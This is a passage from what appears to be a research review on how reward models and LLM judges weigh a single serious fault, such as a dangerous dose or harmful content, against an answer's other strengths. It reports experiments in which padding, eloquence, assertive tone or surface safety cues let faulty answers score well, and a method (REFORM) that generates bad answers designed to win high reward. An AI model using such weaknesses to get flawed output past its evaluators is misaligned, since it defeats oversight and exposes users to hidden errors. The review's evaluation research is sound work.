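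Most of the benchmark is less controlled than this. The mathematics and code pairs come from separate attempts at the same problem, so the right and wrong responses can differ throughout. Most of the safety pairs compare a refusal with a wholly harmful answer, or a useful answer with a needless refusal. Only the 129 general-knowledge prompts, about a tenth of the total, test an answer with an added fault. Even there, the long faulty answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones in the same style, so a model that favours length may prefer them.

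Nemotron rates correctness separately from verbosity, but this did not solve the problem. Its correctness ratings clearly distinguished good from bad responses only on the safety prompts. In mathematics and code, the ratings of right and wrong responses largely overlapped.

A year later, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested 17 of their own reward models on RM-Bench. The best averaged 71.2%, about a point above the 2024 leader. They had built the models to study training choices and made a few bad on purpose, so 71.2% is a poor guide to how well the best reward models could do by then. Progress is clearer on their own benchmark.

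### Induced errors are easier to catch

The factuality part of RewardBench 2 has 475 prompts, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. A reward model succeeds if it scores the accurate answer highest, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Skywork's 2024 model, which led RM-Bench, succeeded on 69.9% of prompts. Its successor of the same size reached 84.6%, and the highest score in the published ranking was 87.2%.

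Some of the inaccurate answers contain mistakes that language models made while trying to answer correctly. Others come from models told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, then Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. Malik and colleagues dropped the prompts on which the two models disagreed, which were about 30% of the total.

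Malik and colleagues also built versions of the test with only natural errors or only induced ones. Reward models did worst on the natural errors, which they take as a sign that these models are good at spotting induced ones. They do not say how large the difference was. The final test mixes the two, with slightly more induced errors than natural ones, because natural errors alone would have left too few prompts.

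One inaccurate answer in the set, about the rules of cricket, says that Test matches award a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. A reward model could mark that down for its odd wording alone, even with no knowledge of cricket. Natural errors tend to be claims that a language model rates as plausible, and a reward model built from a similar language model may rate them as plausible too. A model instructed to plant errors may also plant several, which would make the answer easier to reject.

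Studies that inject faults therefore probably overstate how often reward models detect errors in ordinary use. They may also overstate the penalty, since part of a large drop in score could come from strange wording. Their evidence that strengths can offset a fault is more reliable, because if good formatting can outweigh an error that is easy to catch, it should outweigh a subtle one too.

The effect of a natural error is hard to isolate. An accurate answer and an inaccurate one from different models also differ in tone, length and coverage, any of which could contribute to the gap in score. One remedy is to take a naturally wrong answer and correct the mistake, so that the two versions differ only in a genuine error.

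Malik and colleagues faced the question of averaging or veto when they built another part of the benchmark, which tests precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". They could not say whether a poor response that obeys the instruction is better than an excellent one that breaks it, so they took all four responses to each prompt from the same model to keep quality roughly equal. This makes the test fairer, but it removes the comparison that would show how a reward model weighs a broken instruction against quality.

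### Edits that add harm

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, made edits that changed how harmful a response was. They began with pairs of responses that a reward model had already ranked. GPT-4o picked out the words relevant to one of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity or helpfulness, and rewrote the response around those words. It made the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better, and the researchers checked whether the ranking flipped.

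In one example, a user asks for advice about school exams. Making the better response vague lowered its score, but it still scored higher than the other response. Making it encourage cheating lowered its score below the other's. The harmful edit reduced the score more than the vague one in this case, but whether a ranking flips also depends on how far ahead the better response was to begin with, since a drop that reverses a close ranking may be too small to overcome a wide lead. The rate of flips is therefore only an indirect measure of how much a fault is penalized.

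How strongly a reward model penalised harm depended on its training data. Jiang and colleagues compared two small models with the same architecture but different training data. The one trained on comparisons of harmlessness was more sensitive to added harm. In an example about a private phone number, the other model penalised changes in manner and helpfulness most and showed little sensitivity to the threat to privacy.

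The most revealing case concerns a user who asks about betting on dog fights. One response avoids the question and the other engages with it. Jiang and colleagues scored edited versions of both with two larger models, each with 8 billion parameters and a high place on the original RewardBench:

- Adding harmful detail to the evasive response lowered its score in both models.
- Making the evasive response say that it could help raised its score in one of them, a version of Skywork's reward model.
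- Adding detail about how to spot a winning dog to the response that already engaged with the question raised its score in both.

Compensatory scoring would explain the last result if the extra detail raised the score more than the extra harm lowered it. A veto that gives every harmful response the same score would not explain it, because the extra detail could not raise the score. A lexicographic veto would allow it, because it compares strengths when both responses have a serious fault. The result for the offer to help is harder to reconcile with a veto, because that edit added a fault to a response that had avoided one. However, all three results come from one prompt, and GPT-4o's edits often changed several things at once.

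A larger test used a much smaller edit. Many evasive responses in the data contain a question like "What do you mean?", and GPT-4o had often made them ruder by inserting "the hell". Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such pairs and counted how often each reward model gave the rude version the higher score. The three small models did so in 51% to 75% of cases, and the two larger ones did better, at 30% and 15%. The edit isolates a single fault, but rudeness is a minor one, and the test didn't measure how much the insult changed the score.

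### Estimating the price of a fault

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated such prices from existing responses. They took Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, which has 160,800 pairs, and had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a linear regression:

reward = baseline for the prompt + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error

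Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not, so β is how many points higher a text with the feature scores when the other features stay the same. The researchers compared two versions of a small open reward model, one from before training on Anthropic's data and one from after. The coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 before the training, meaning that harmful text scored higher than harmless text with the same other features, and 2.09 after. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

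The later model's scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2, so the difference between harmful and harmless text was about a seventh of the range. Taken at face value, the regression suggests that eloquence makes up for nearly two-fifths of that difference. But it would produce a trade-off like this even if the model applied a veto, because it assumes that each feature has the same effect on the score in every text.

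Suppose a reward model gives every harmful text 0, eloquent or not, every harmless but plain text 2, and every harmless and eloquent text 3. If the four combinations are equally common, the regression gives harmlessness a coefficient of 2.5 and eloquence a coefficient of 0.5, which wrongly implies that eloquence adds half a point to harmful text too. To detect that harmfulness cancels the benefit of eloquence, the regression needs a term for texts that are both harmless and eloquent. In this example, that term's coefficient would be 1 and the coefficient for eloquence alone would be 0.

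The labels are also limited because the harmful and harmless texts differ in ways that 19 features do not capture, so 2.09 is an association and not the effect of adding harm. Revel and colleagues also edited some texts, and found that rewriting texts in a more positive tone often made the reward model disagree more with people's preferences.

### When the edit changes more than the fault

A language model told to change one thing in a text often changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) noticed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, whatever the instructions. If a researcher compares the reward scores of the original and the rewrite, the difference includes the effect of the corrected typos as well as that of the intended change.

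Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. To measure the effect of a harmful passage, for example, GPT-4o would first remove the passage and then rewrite the result to put one back. The estimate is

effect of the passage = score of the second rewrite − score of the first rewrite

Both texts have now been through GPT-4o, so its habitual corrections appear in both and cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method on a question with a known answer, since beginning a film review with a vowel should not affect its reward model score. They added typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel and left the others alone. One review full of typing errors scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typing, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the errors, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with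 the first rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel had lowered the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typing errors, while estimates from single rewrites and simple averages grew steadily worse.

They proved that the method gives the right average if GPT-4o's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and the effect of those changes simply adds to the rest of the score. The second assumption fails when harm acts as a veto. Suppose a harmless answer scores 3 with typing errors and 5 without them, and any harmful answer scores 0. Adding harm to the answer with typing errors lowers its score by 3 points, but the double rewrite compares two answers without typing errors and so estimates a drop of 5. That estimate is too large,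 though it still shows that harm removes the answer's entire score.

The method also gives separate averages for responses that have an attribute and responses that lack it, and Reber and colleagues point out that the two can differ substantially. Such a difference could be a useful sign of a veto. Under a veto, adding one serious fault to a clean answer removes all its credit, so repairing only one fault in an answer that has two doesn't raise its score.

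The method changed some accepted results when applied to well-known reward models. Simple averages had greatly overstated the effect of length. One model that its developers had designed to be less biased towards long answers had improved less than it seemed, and may have begun to penalise complexity. The tests covered length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment, so they don't measure how much a harmful passage lowers a response's score.

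### Training on edited answers

Researchers can also use edited answers as training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome that does this. A language model lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then writes a version of the answer that is worse on one attribute, or better if the answer was weak there. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

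Other pairs teach the reward model what to ignore. Crome takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question, where neither is any use. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss for such a pair is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

which is lowest when d is zero. The two answers may differ in length or formatting, so the reward model learns not to give points for those differences alone. The researchers keep only the edited pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or is unsure about.

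Tests of Crome on the original RewardBench used several base models. In a Bradley–Terry reward model built on Google's Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on safety items was 69.3% with ordinary training, 73.1% with a rival method called RRM that also adds artificial comparisons, and 84.1% with Crome. With other base models, the biggest gain over RRM was sometimes in reasoning. Results on difficult chat items were mixed, and Crome scored 3.3 points below RRM on them with Gemma-2-9B. In best-of-N sampling, the responses Crome selected complied with harmful requests less often than those selected by the other reward models, and refused harmless requests at a similar rate.

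These gains show that training on edits makes a reward model more sensitive to faults, but they don't show that it learns a veto. Crome compares a damaged answer with its undamaged version, and a model that averages its scores for the parts of an answer would rank every such pair correctly. To teach a veto, the training data would also need pairs in which an excellent answer with one dangerous fault is ranked below a plain answer without one.

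The theory behind Crome leaves room for such a rule. Srivastava and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the true reward is a quadratic formula over yes-or-no attributes, meaning that it can include products of two attributes. Let v be 1 if an answer has no serious fault and 0 if it has one, and let s₁ to sₖ be its strengths. A single veto on their sum is then

v × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) = vs₁ + vs₂ + … + vsₖ

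which has only products of two. Their result says that enough perfect edits would recover the weights of such a formula approximately. Two separate vetoes would need products of three, which the result does not cover, and real edits are not perfect.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that looks for a reward model's mistakes by generating new answers instead of editing old ones. REFORM starts with a language model trained to give bad answers. At each step, it considers the most likely next tokens and picks one that raises the reward, with a term to keep the text fluent. The result should be a bad answer with a high score. REFORM also works in reverse, using a well-behaved model and picking tokens that lower the reward, which produces good answers with low scores.

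REFORM does this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fits best. It keeps a new bad answer only if the reward model scores it above the original pair's preferred answer, and a new good answer only if it scores below the rejected one. The researchers then train a new reward model on the old and new pairs together. Something has outweighed or hidden the faults in the bad answers that REFORM keeps, so these pairs are more direct evidence about compensation than Crome's. However, they do not show whether the faults were outweighed or hidden, and the answers need not be excellent in other respects.

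Pathmanathan and Huang tested the new reward models on responses with added padding, and on others with harmful words capitalised, repeated or misspelt. On average, these changes reduced the new models' accuracy less than that of ordinarily trained models, although capitals were a slight exception. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset, a loss of three and nine pairs respectively out of 512 in each.

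### Varying the severity and share of a fault

None of these experiments varies only the severity of a fault or only the share of the response it takes up. The padding test comes closest, because padding shrinks the harmful share of a response without removing any harm. But padding adds nothing of value, so the test does not measure whether real strengths would offset the fault. It also measures changes in accuracy rather than in reward score.

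A decisive experiment would vary both the number of useful points and the severity of the fault. Researchers could start with medical answers in which language models had made natural mistakes, and have doctors correct them to produce clean versions. They would then prepare each answer with 4, 8 and 16 useful points, and give every version either no fault, a misspelt drug name, a dose slightly too high or a dose ten times too high. The faulty sentence would keep the same length and position. A harmless change of the same size, such as a different but equally correct dose, would show how much any edit moves the score. Each length would also need a version with padding in place of the added points, to separate the effect of good advice from the effect of length.

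If the drop in score from the tenfold dose stayed the same or shrank as useful points were added, the model would be compensating. If the drop grew, and every answer with the tenfold dose scored about the same, the model would be applying a veto. A very large fixed penalty could look much like a veto in practice, so the researchers would also have to check whether the best answer with the dangerous dose ever outscored the weakest answer without it. They could compare scores only between answers to the same prompt, because Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero across prompts.

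The severity levels would show whether the penalty depends on how dangerous a fault is or only on how often annotators noticed it. Tenfold changes in a dose of vitamin C and a dose of paracetamol look alike in the text, but the second is far more dangerous. If the score dropped by a similar amount for both, that would suggest the reward model was reacting to the wrong number and not to the danger. The rewriting should be cheap, since Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to produce both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews. Most of the money would go to paying doctors to check the answers.

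## How people and language-model judges rate answers with one serious fault

Reward models learn how to treat faults from the people and LLM judges who rate their training examples, and these raters too can either miss a fault or notice it and deduct too little. If raters notice a fault with probability d, and those who notice it deduct w points, the average deduction is

d × w

Suppose half the raters notice a dangerous dose and deduct 8 points. The average rating falls by 4 points, the same as if everyone had noticed the dose and deducted 4. A reward model trained on the averages would learn the same penalty in both cases, but the cases need different remedies. Expert raters and better evidence make detection more likely, while the size of the deduction depends on the instructions and on how raters combine good and bad parts. An overall rating does not show whether a rater missed the fault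 or deducted little for it, so researchers also need the raters' explanations or a separate question about the fault.

### What crowd workers miss

Some of the earliest evidence on modern chatbots comes from *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023). Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, and corrected the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Some versions contained factual errors and others spelling or grammar mistakes, and each kind came in lengths of about 100 and about 50 words. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

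A group of 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs. Twenty annotators with more education, whom Wu and Aji call experts, compared a sample of 200 pairs, and GPT-4 and Claude-1 served as LLM judges. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of R points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400)), with a tie counting as half a win.

| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
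|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| About three minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammar mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

By these ratings, crowd workers would prefer a correct long answer to a long one with three major errors only 59% of the time. They would prefer that flawed long answer to a short correct one 58% of the time, whereas the experts and both LLM judges ranked the short correct answer higher. The paper's main finding, that raters tolerate factual errors more than brevity or bad grammar, therefore fits the crowd workers best. The experts were that tolerant only of a single minor error.

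The crowd workers seem mostly to have missed the errors. When Wu and Aji asked them about accuracy alone, they still rated short answers with major errors almost as highly as short correct ones (955 against 963). GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones overall, but below them on accuracy alone (993 against 1158). It could evidently detect many of the errors, and in the overall comparison the extra detail outweighed them, although the narrower question may also have led it to check more carefully. Wu and Aji also read GPT-4's explanations and found cases where it had identified factual errors but still chose an answer with several major ones over a short correct one.

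Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how much each kind of error lowers a text's overall rating. One group of crowd workers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing a reasonable request had the largest penalty, and factual errors had a much smaller one. Harmful content appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, too few to estimate its penalty.

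People may care about factual errors more than the small penalty for them suggests. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write in a cautious or an authoritative tone, and checked a sample of the texts for errors themselves. Crowd workers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. More assertive texts also got higher quality ratings (correlation 0.68). If many workers miss an error because the text sounds confident, the regression will show only a small penalty for it.

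Hosking and colleagues also showed workers some answers to a different question. Workers marked them as having more factual errors, even though an off-topic answer is no more likely to be false. This is a negative form of the *halo effect*, in which an impression of one quality changes the ratings of others. A good impression could similarly lead raters to miss a fault.

### Scales that put mixed answers in the middle

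Raters who notice every fault may still give a mixed answer a middling score because they are following the rating scale. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, includes a grading prompt for exam answers that allots 20 of the 100 points to the correctness of the results. An answer whose main results are right gets about 18 to 20 of these points, and one that is broadly right but has an essential result wrong gets about 10 to 14. The essential error therefore lowers the score by between 4 and 10 points out of 100 on this criterion.

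The same prompt tells the judge not to punish an error twice, so later reasoning that follows properly from an earlier wrong result can still earn credit. That is fair in an exam, which measures a student's skill. But in the reply to the parent of a feverish child, the judge would be giving credit for a clear explanation of how often to repeat the wrong dose.

Examiners can disagree sharply about how much one fault should lower an answer's score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that reached the right conclusion but did not cite the legal provision that decided the case. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave 1 called the missing provision decisive, while the one who gave 7 thought the answer implied it. Three LLM judges gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6, and all of them noted the missing citation. One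 called the provision decisive but still classed the reasoning as acceptable.

The LLM judges gave scores close to the human average of 5.3, although no examiner had scored the answer near that. A reward model trained on averaged ratings would learn a similar middling score, which would hide the first examiner's near-rejection of the answer. This is only one of the 15 answers that the examiners all graded, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

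### Rating support and harm claim by claim

Researchers can separate detection from weighting by collecting a rating for each. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) did this for answers to veterinary questions. Six language models answered 67 questions based on real queries, citing excerpts from research articles. The researchers sampled passages from the answers and split them into 4,068 claims. Three annotators rated each claim. At least one was a vet with three or more years in practice, and the others were veterinary students or recent graduates.

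For each claim, annotators judged whether the cited excerpts supported it. In a separate task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much harm could follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, without seeing the excerpts. The harm rating did not depend on whether the claim was wrong, so a correct dose and an incorrect one could both get 5.

The score for a passage then combines the two ratings. If w is a claim's harm rating, the formula is

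S = 1 − (sum of w^2.426 over unsupported claims) / (sum of w^2.426 over all claims)

Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that, if every harm level were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. A claim rated 5 therefore counts about as much as 50 claims rated 1.

If an answer has seven supported claims rated 2 and one unsupported dose claim rated 5, the plain share of supported claims is 0.875, but the risk-weighted score is only 0.43. The rule is still compensatory, since adding 20 supported claims rated 3 would raise the score to 0.87. This is dilution, in which a harmful passage counts for less as the harmless text around it grows. Dilution also affects safety classifiers. A second version of the score avoids it by summing w^2.426 over the unsupported claims alone, so the dose claim adds a penalty of 49.6 however many supported claims surround it.

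LLM judges matched the annotators well on the separate ratings. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a rank correlation with the annotators of 0.80 on support and 0.73 on harm. On the version that adds up penalties, its correlation was 0.75 with the harm ratings included and 0.68 without them. On the version that divides by total weight, including the harm ratings made no clear difference.

When the researchers asked the same model for a risk-adjusted score in a single step, its scores had a correlation of only 0.45 with the annotators' combined passage scores, compared with 0.78 when a formula combined the model's separate ratings. This suggests that LLM judges are better at rating the parts than at combining them. But the researchers didn't ask the annotators to rate whole passages. They calculated the annotators' combined scores with the same formula, so a judge could disagree with those scores and still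 agree with a vet's overall opinion.

The separate ratings can also be used for a rule closer to a veto, which flags any passage containing an unsupported claim whose harm rating reaches a threshold. The strongest judges flagged at least 80% of the passages that were high-risk according to the annotators' ratings. They also flagged some that were not, largely because they rated potential harm more severely than the annotators did.

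The annotators agreed only moderately about harm. Their agreement was 0.47 for harm and 0.62 for support, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A statistical model of the ratings suggested that they differed mostly in how they used the harm scale, with some consistently stricter than others. The method checks claims against the excerpts, so a false claim passes if its source contains the same mistake.

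### Clinical records with one injected fault

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges often agreed moderately or strongly with human experts, though agreement varied widely by task. But a judge can agree with experts on most answers and still miss a rare dangerous one.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this directly by adding single faults to correct work. AI agents carried out tasks in a simulated electronic health record, such as looking up a test result and ordering a medicine. Ghafouri selected 193 correct runs, including 56 that followed scripts written from reference solutions, and made 416 copies with one fault each. The eight kinds of fault included the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a skipped laboratory test and a reported value that contradicted the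 patient's record. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields.

Six LLM judges marked each run safe or unsafe without seeing its correct or faulty counterpart. Ghafouri varied how much they saw. The first level included only the task and the agent's final answer. The second added the agent's actions, the third added the data returned by the health record, and the fourth added the agent's written reasoning. She also varied the instructions, which asked for an overall verdict, a step-by-step check or a check against a clinical safety list.

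The main measure was discrimination, the share of faulty runs that judges flagged minus the share of matching correct runs that they flagged. A judge that flags every run catches every fault but scores zero. The table separates faults that left the agent's final answer unchanged from those that changed it.

| Evidence shown | Instruction | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed | Most severe faults missed | Correct runs flagged |
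|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Overall | −0.01 | 0.01 | 11% | 56% |
| Final answer | Step by step | −0.01 | 0.00 | 21% | 54% |
| Plus actions | Overall | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0% | 44% |
| Plus actions | Step by step | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0% | 39% |
| Plus record data | Step by step | 0.81 | 0.68 | 3% | 7% |
| Plus reasoning | Overall | 0.80 | 0.69 | 8% | 8% |
| Plus reasoning | Step by step | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |
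| Plus reasoning | Safety list | 0.83 | 0.65 | 3% | 6% |

When asked for an overall verdict, judges who saw only the final answer flagged 89% of the most severe faults. Those faults had left the final answer unchanged, so the judges could not tell the faulty runs from the correct ones, and the 89% is not evidence of good detection. Seeing the record data affected false alarms the most. Changing the instructions while keeping the evidence the same changed discrimination by at most 0.10. The harmless edits had little effect, which suggests that the judges were reacting to the faults and not to the editing itself.

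When given all the evidence and the step-by-step instruction, the judges flagged 84% of the faulty runs on average. Individual judges ranged from 71% to 96%, with false-alarm rates from 1% to 14%. The judges flagged 98% of the wrong-patient faults and 93% of the tenfold dose errors, but only 49% of the runs where the agent misreported a value. They flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped laboratory test, but discrimination for this fault was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct runs.

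The agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. Although MedGemma 27B is a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, it missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Only 12 of the 416 faults were in the most severe category, and Ghafouri assigned severity by rule, without clinician review.

Most of these results concern whether judges detect faults. The judges had to say whether a run was safe, so one dangerous action should have been enough for an "unsafe" verdict. But some judges saw a fault and still called the run safe. In an exploratory review of 40 "safe" verdicts, Ghafouri found nine whose explanations acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the record. Better evidence would not have corrected those nine verdicts, because the judges had already recognized the contradiction.

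Counting every objection as a success can also inflate detection rates. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges noticed that an answer relied on a clause that was no longer in force. Given both the old and new versions of the document, two open models caught 62% and 76% of the faults if any objection counted. The rates fell to 33% and 24% when the judge had to name the replaced clause and give the right reason. The exact figures are uncertain because the program that scored the objections agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies.

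### Faults that judges see but misjudge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures in systems that use an LLM judge to improve AI agents. In one project, the judge rated code repositories from 1 to 5. It praised one service's conventional code style and gave it a 4, although the service kept reserving memory without releasing it, a defect that crashes the program under sustained load. A human expert gave it a 1. The judge may have missed the defect.

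Another case is harder to explain that way. A code library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge examined the error-handling code but described it as defensive, counting a serious defect as a strength, and gave the library a 4.

The opposite mistake occurred in contract review. A clause contained an unlawful 36-month term with automatic renewal, and also a stray semicolon. The agent correctly reported the term as the main violation, but the judge failed it for not reporting the semicolon. A veto that relied on this judge's assessment of severity could reject good answers over trivial faults and let dangerous ones through.

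Wahi tried to correct the code judge by rewriting its instructions, including rules that capped the score for particular defects. Exact agreement with the reference scores started at 46.3% and stayed between 42.6% and 46.3% over four rounds of changes. It rose to 51.9% only when the judge had to write its explanation before its score. A cap in a prompt works only if the judge detects the defect and then applies the cap. Code could apply the cap instead, but the judge would still have to report the defect.

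These are selected cases from one developer's systems, and all the judges came from one model family. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest. The cases show that judges sometimes misjudge severity, but not how often they do so.

In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four LLM judges graded 224 mathematics solutions by high-school students, using the same marking scheme as human graders. Even the most accurate judge differed from the human score by two points or more on 26% of the solutions. A second human grader checked 50 solutions and never differed by that much.

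The researchers sorted the 64 solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by at least two points. The largest group, 26 cases, involved the severity of errors, where the judge often gave partial credit that the human graders had withheld. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved unusual formatting or skipped steps. Giving too much partial credit looks more like weighting an error too lightly than missing it, but the score alone cannot show that the judge identified what was wrong.

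Gemini 3 Pro graded solutions by language models more accurately than solutions by students. Its scores were off by two points or more on 13% of the models' solutions, compared with 29% of the students'. Reward models mostly score text by language models, so the lower rate is probably more relevant to how they are used.

### Halo in language-model judges

The halo effect could make an excellent answer's faults look smaller, even to a judge that scores each quality separately. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured this effect in twelve LLM judges grading 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, and fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting data. Sunkavalli predicted each score from the essay's quality and the judge's strictness, then checked whether the differences between actual and predicted scores were correlated across criteria. The correlation is positive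 if a judge that is too generous about an essay's grammar also tends to be too generous about its argument.

On the Portuguese essays, the correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the language-model judges. For trained human graders, it was up to 0.07 on one set of English essays and up to 0.26 on another. The planned comparison narrowly suggested a stronger halo effect in the language-model judges than in the human graders, but it mixed two languages and two marking schemes.

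Sunkavalli then had the judges grade the English essays on the same criteria as the human graders, and the result reversed. On one set of essays, the judges' median correlation was 0.19, and the human graders' correlations were 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human graders' correlations were 0.53 and 0.59. The human figures had also changed, because the estimate depends on which raters the statistical model includes. Sunkavalli therefore found no credible evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained people, but treats the question as open because the second comparison was not part of the original plan.

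The study measured average correlations across ordinary essays, so it is only indirect evidence about an excellent answer with one dangerous fault. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested a closer case. It gave 11 LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which had an extra surface feature associated with safe answers. For the most influential feature, most judges clearly favoured the version that had it, even though both versions were equally safe. The effect was much smaller when the judges compared answers from different models, as they usually would in practice.

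Neither larger models nor judges that agreed more with people were necessarily more resistant to these features. Panels of several judges were more resistant than single judges but still not immune. The judges in this test date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed. Even so, agreement with people is not enough, because if most safe answers in a test set share a surface feature, a judge can score well by recognising the feature without assessing the harm.

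### Judging one criterion at a time

A common remedy for halo is to ask the judge about each criterion in a separate call. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges in another exploratory test. The median halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Wu and Aji's results for GPT-4 are consistent with this. Its ranking followed the severity of factual errors more closely when it judged accuracy separately.

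Kartáč and colleagues found a smaller benefit from asking about support and harm in separate prompts. When they put both questions in a single prompt, Gemini 3.6 Flash's correlation with the annotators on support fell from 0.80 to 0.77. Gemma 4 31B showed no significant change, and its combined score moved slightly closer to the annotators'.

Other evidence suggests that separate questions don't always help. Wu and Aji's crowd workers were still poor at spotting errors when they judged accuracy separately. In Hosking and colleagues' study, an assertive tone or an off-topic answer influenced workers even when they were marking specific errors rather than overall quality. An LLM judge that receives the whole response with each question could be influenced in the same way.

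In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used nine sets of human ratings to test three LLM judges. The judges assessed about 5,000 text-criterion pairs, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric in view. The researchers mainly compared these judges with cheaper models that return only probabilities, and they reached the same conclusions with both ways of judging. They measured accuracy, which could stay the same even if halo fell, because a judge can make just as many mistakes with less correlation across criteria.

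Separate calls also don't remove errors that different judges share. When one of the cheaper models was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. Ghafouri found a similar limit. Combining all six judges raised discrimination only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge.

Even if scoring each criterion in a separate call removed halo completely, a formula would still have to combine the scores. Suppose an answer containing a dangerous dose scores 9 on four criteria, and halo raises its score on the fifth, safety, from 2 to 6. Its mean is 8.4 with halo and 7.6 without, so either way it beats a safe but mediocre answer that scores 7 on all five. Rejecting any answer that scores below 5 on safety would reverse that order, but only without halo, because a safety score of 6 would pass.

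## Inside the models: diluted evidence and shared neurons

A high score for a dangerous answer does not show whether the reward model failed to detect the danger or gave it too little weight. The model's internal activations should differ between the two cases, so some researchers examine them directly.

### How the last token collects evidence

A transformer represents each token of a text as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In every layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To update the last token, a head gives each token i a relevance score zᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

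aᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

The head then uses these weights to average information from all the tokens. After the final layer, the model computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers at the last token (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Probing Preference Representations*). Evidence of a dangerous dose can therefore affect the reward only if it reaches that token.

The weights in an attention head add up to 1, so any added text takes weight from the existing text. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens with a relevance score of 4, and all other tokens score 0. Since e⁴ is about 55, the passage counts as much as 2,730 ordinary tokens. It gets 93% of the head's attention among 200 other tokens, but 8% among 32,000. Later layers could still respond strongly to that weak signal, so dilution in one head doesn't necessarily change the reward score.

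Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, studied attention in a reward model trained on Anthropic's data. Zang masked more and more of each conversation, starting from the front, and the model's accuracy held steady until about 80% was masked. When the model ranked a pair wrongly, its attention tended to spike near the end. Zang concludes that reward models give too much weight to late tokens. But the two responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so much of the masked text could not have helped the model tell them apart.

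### A harmful passage in a growing text

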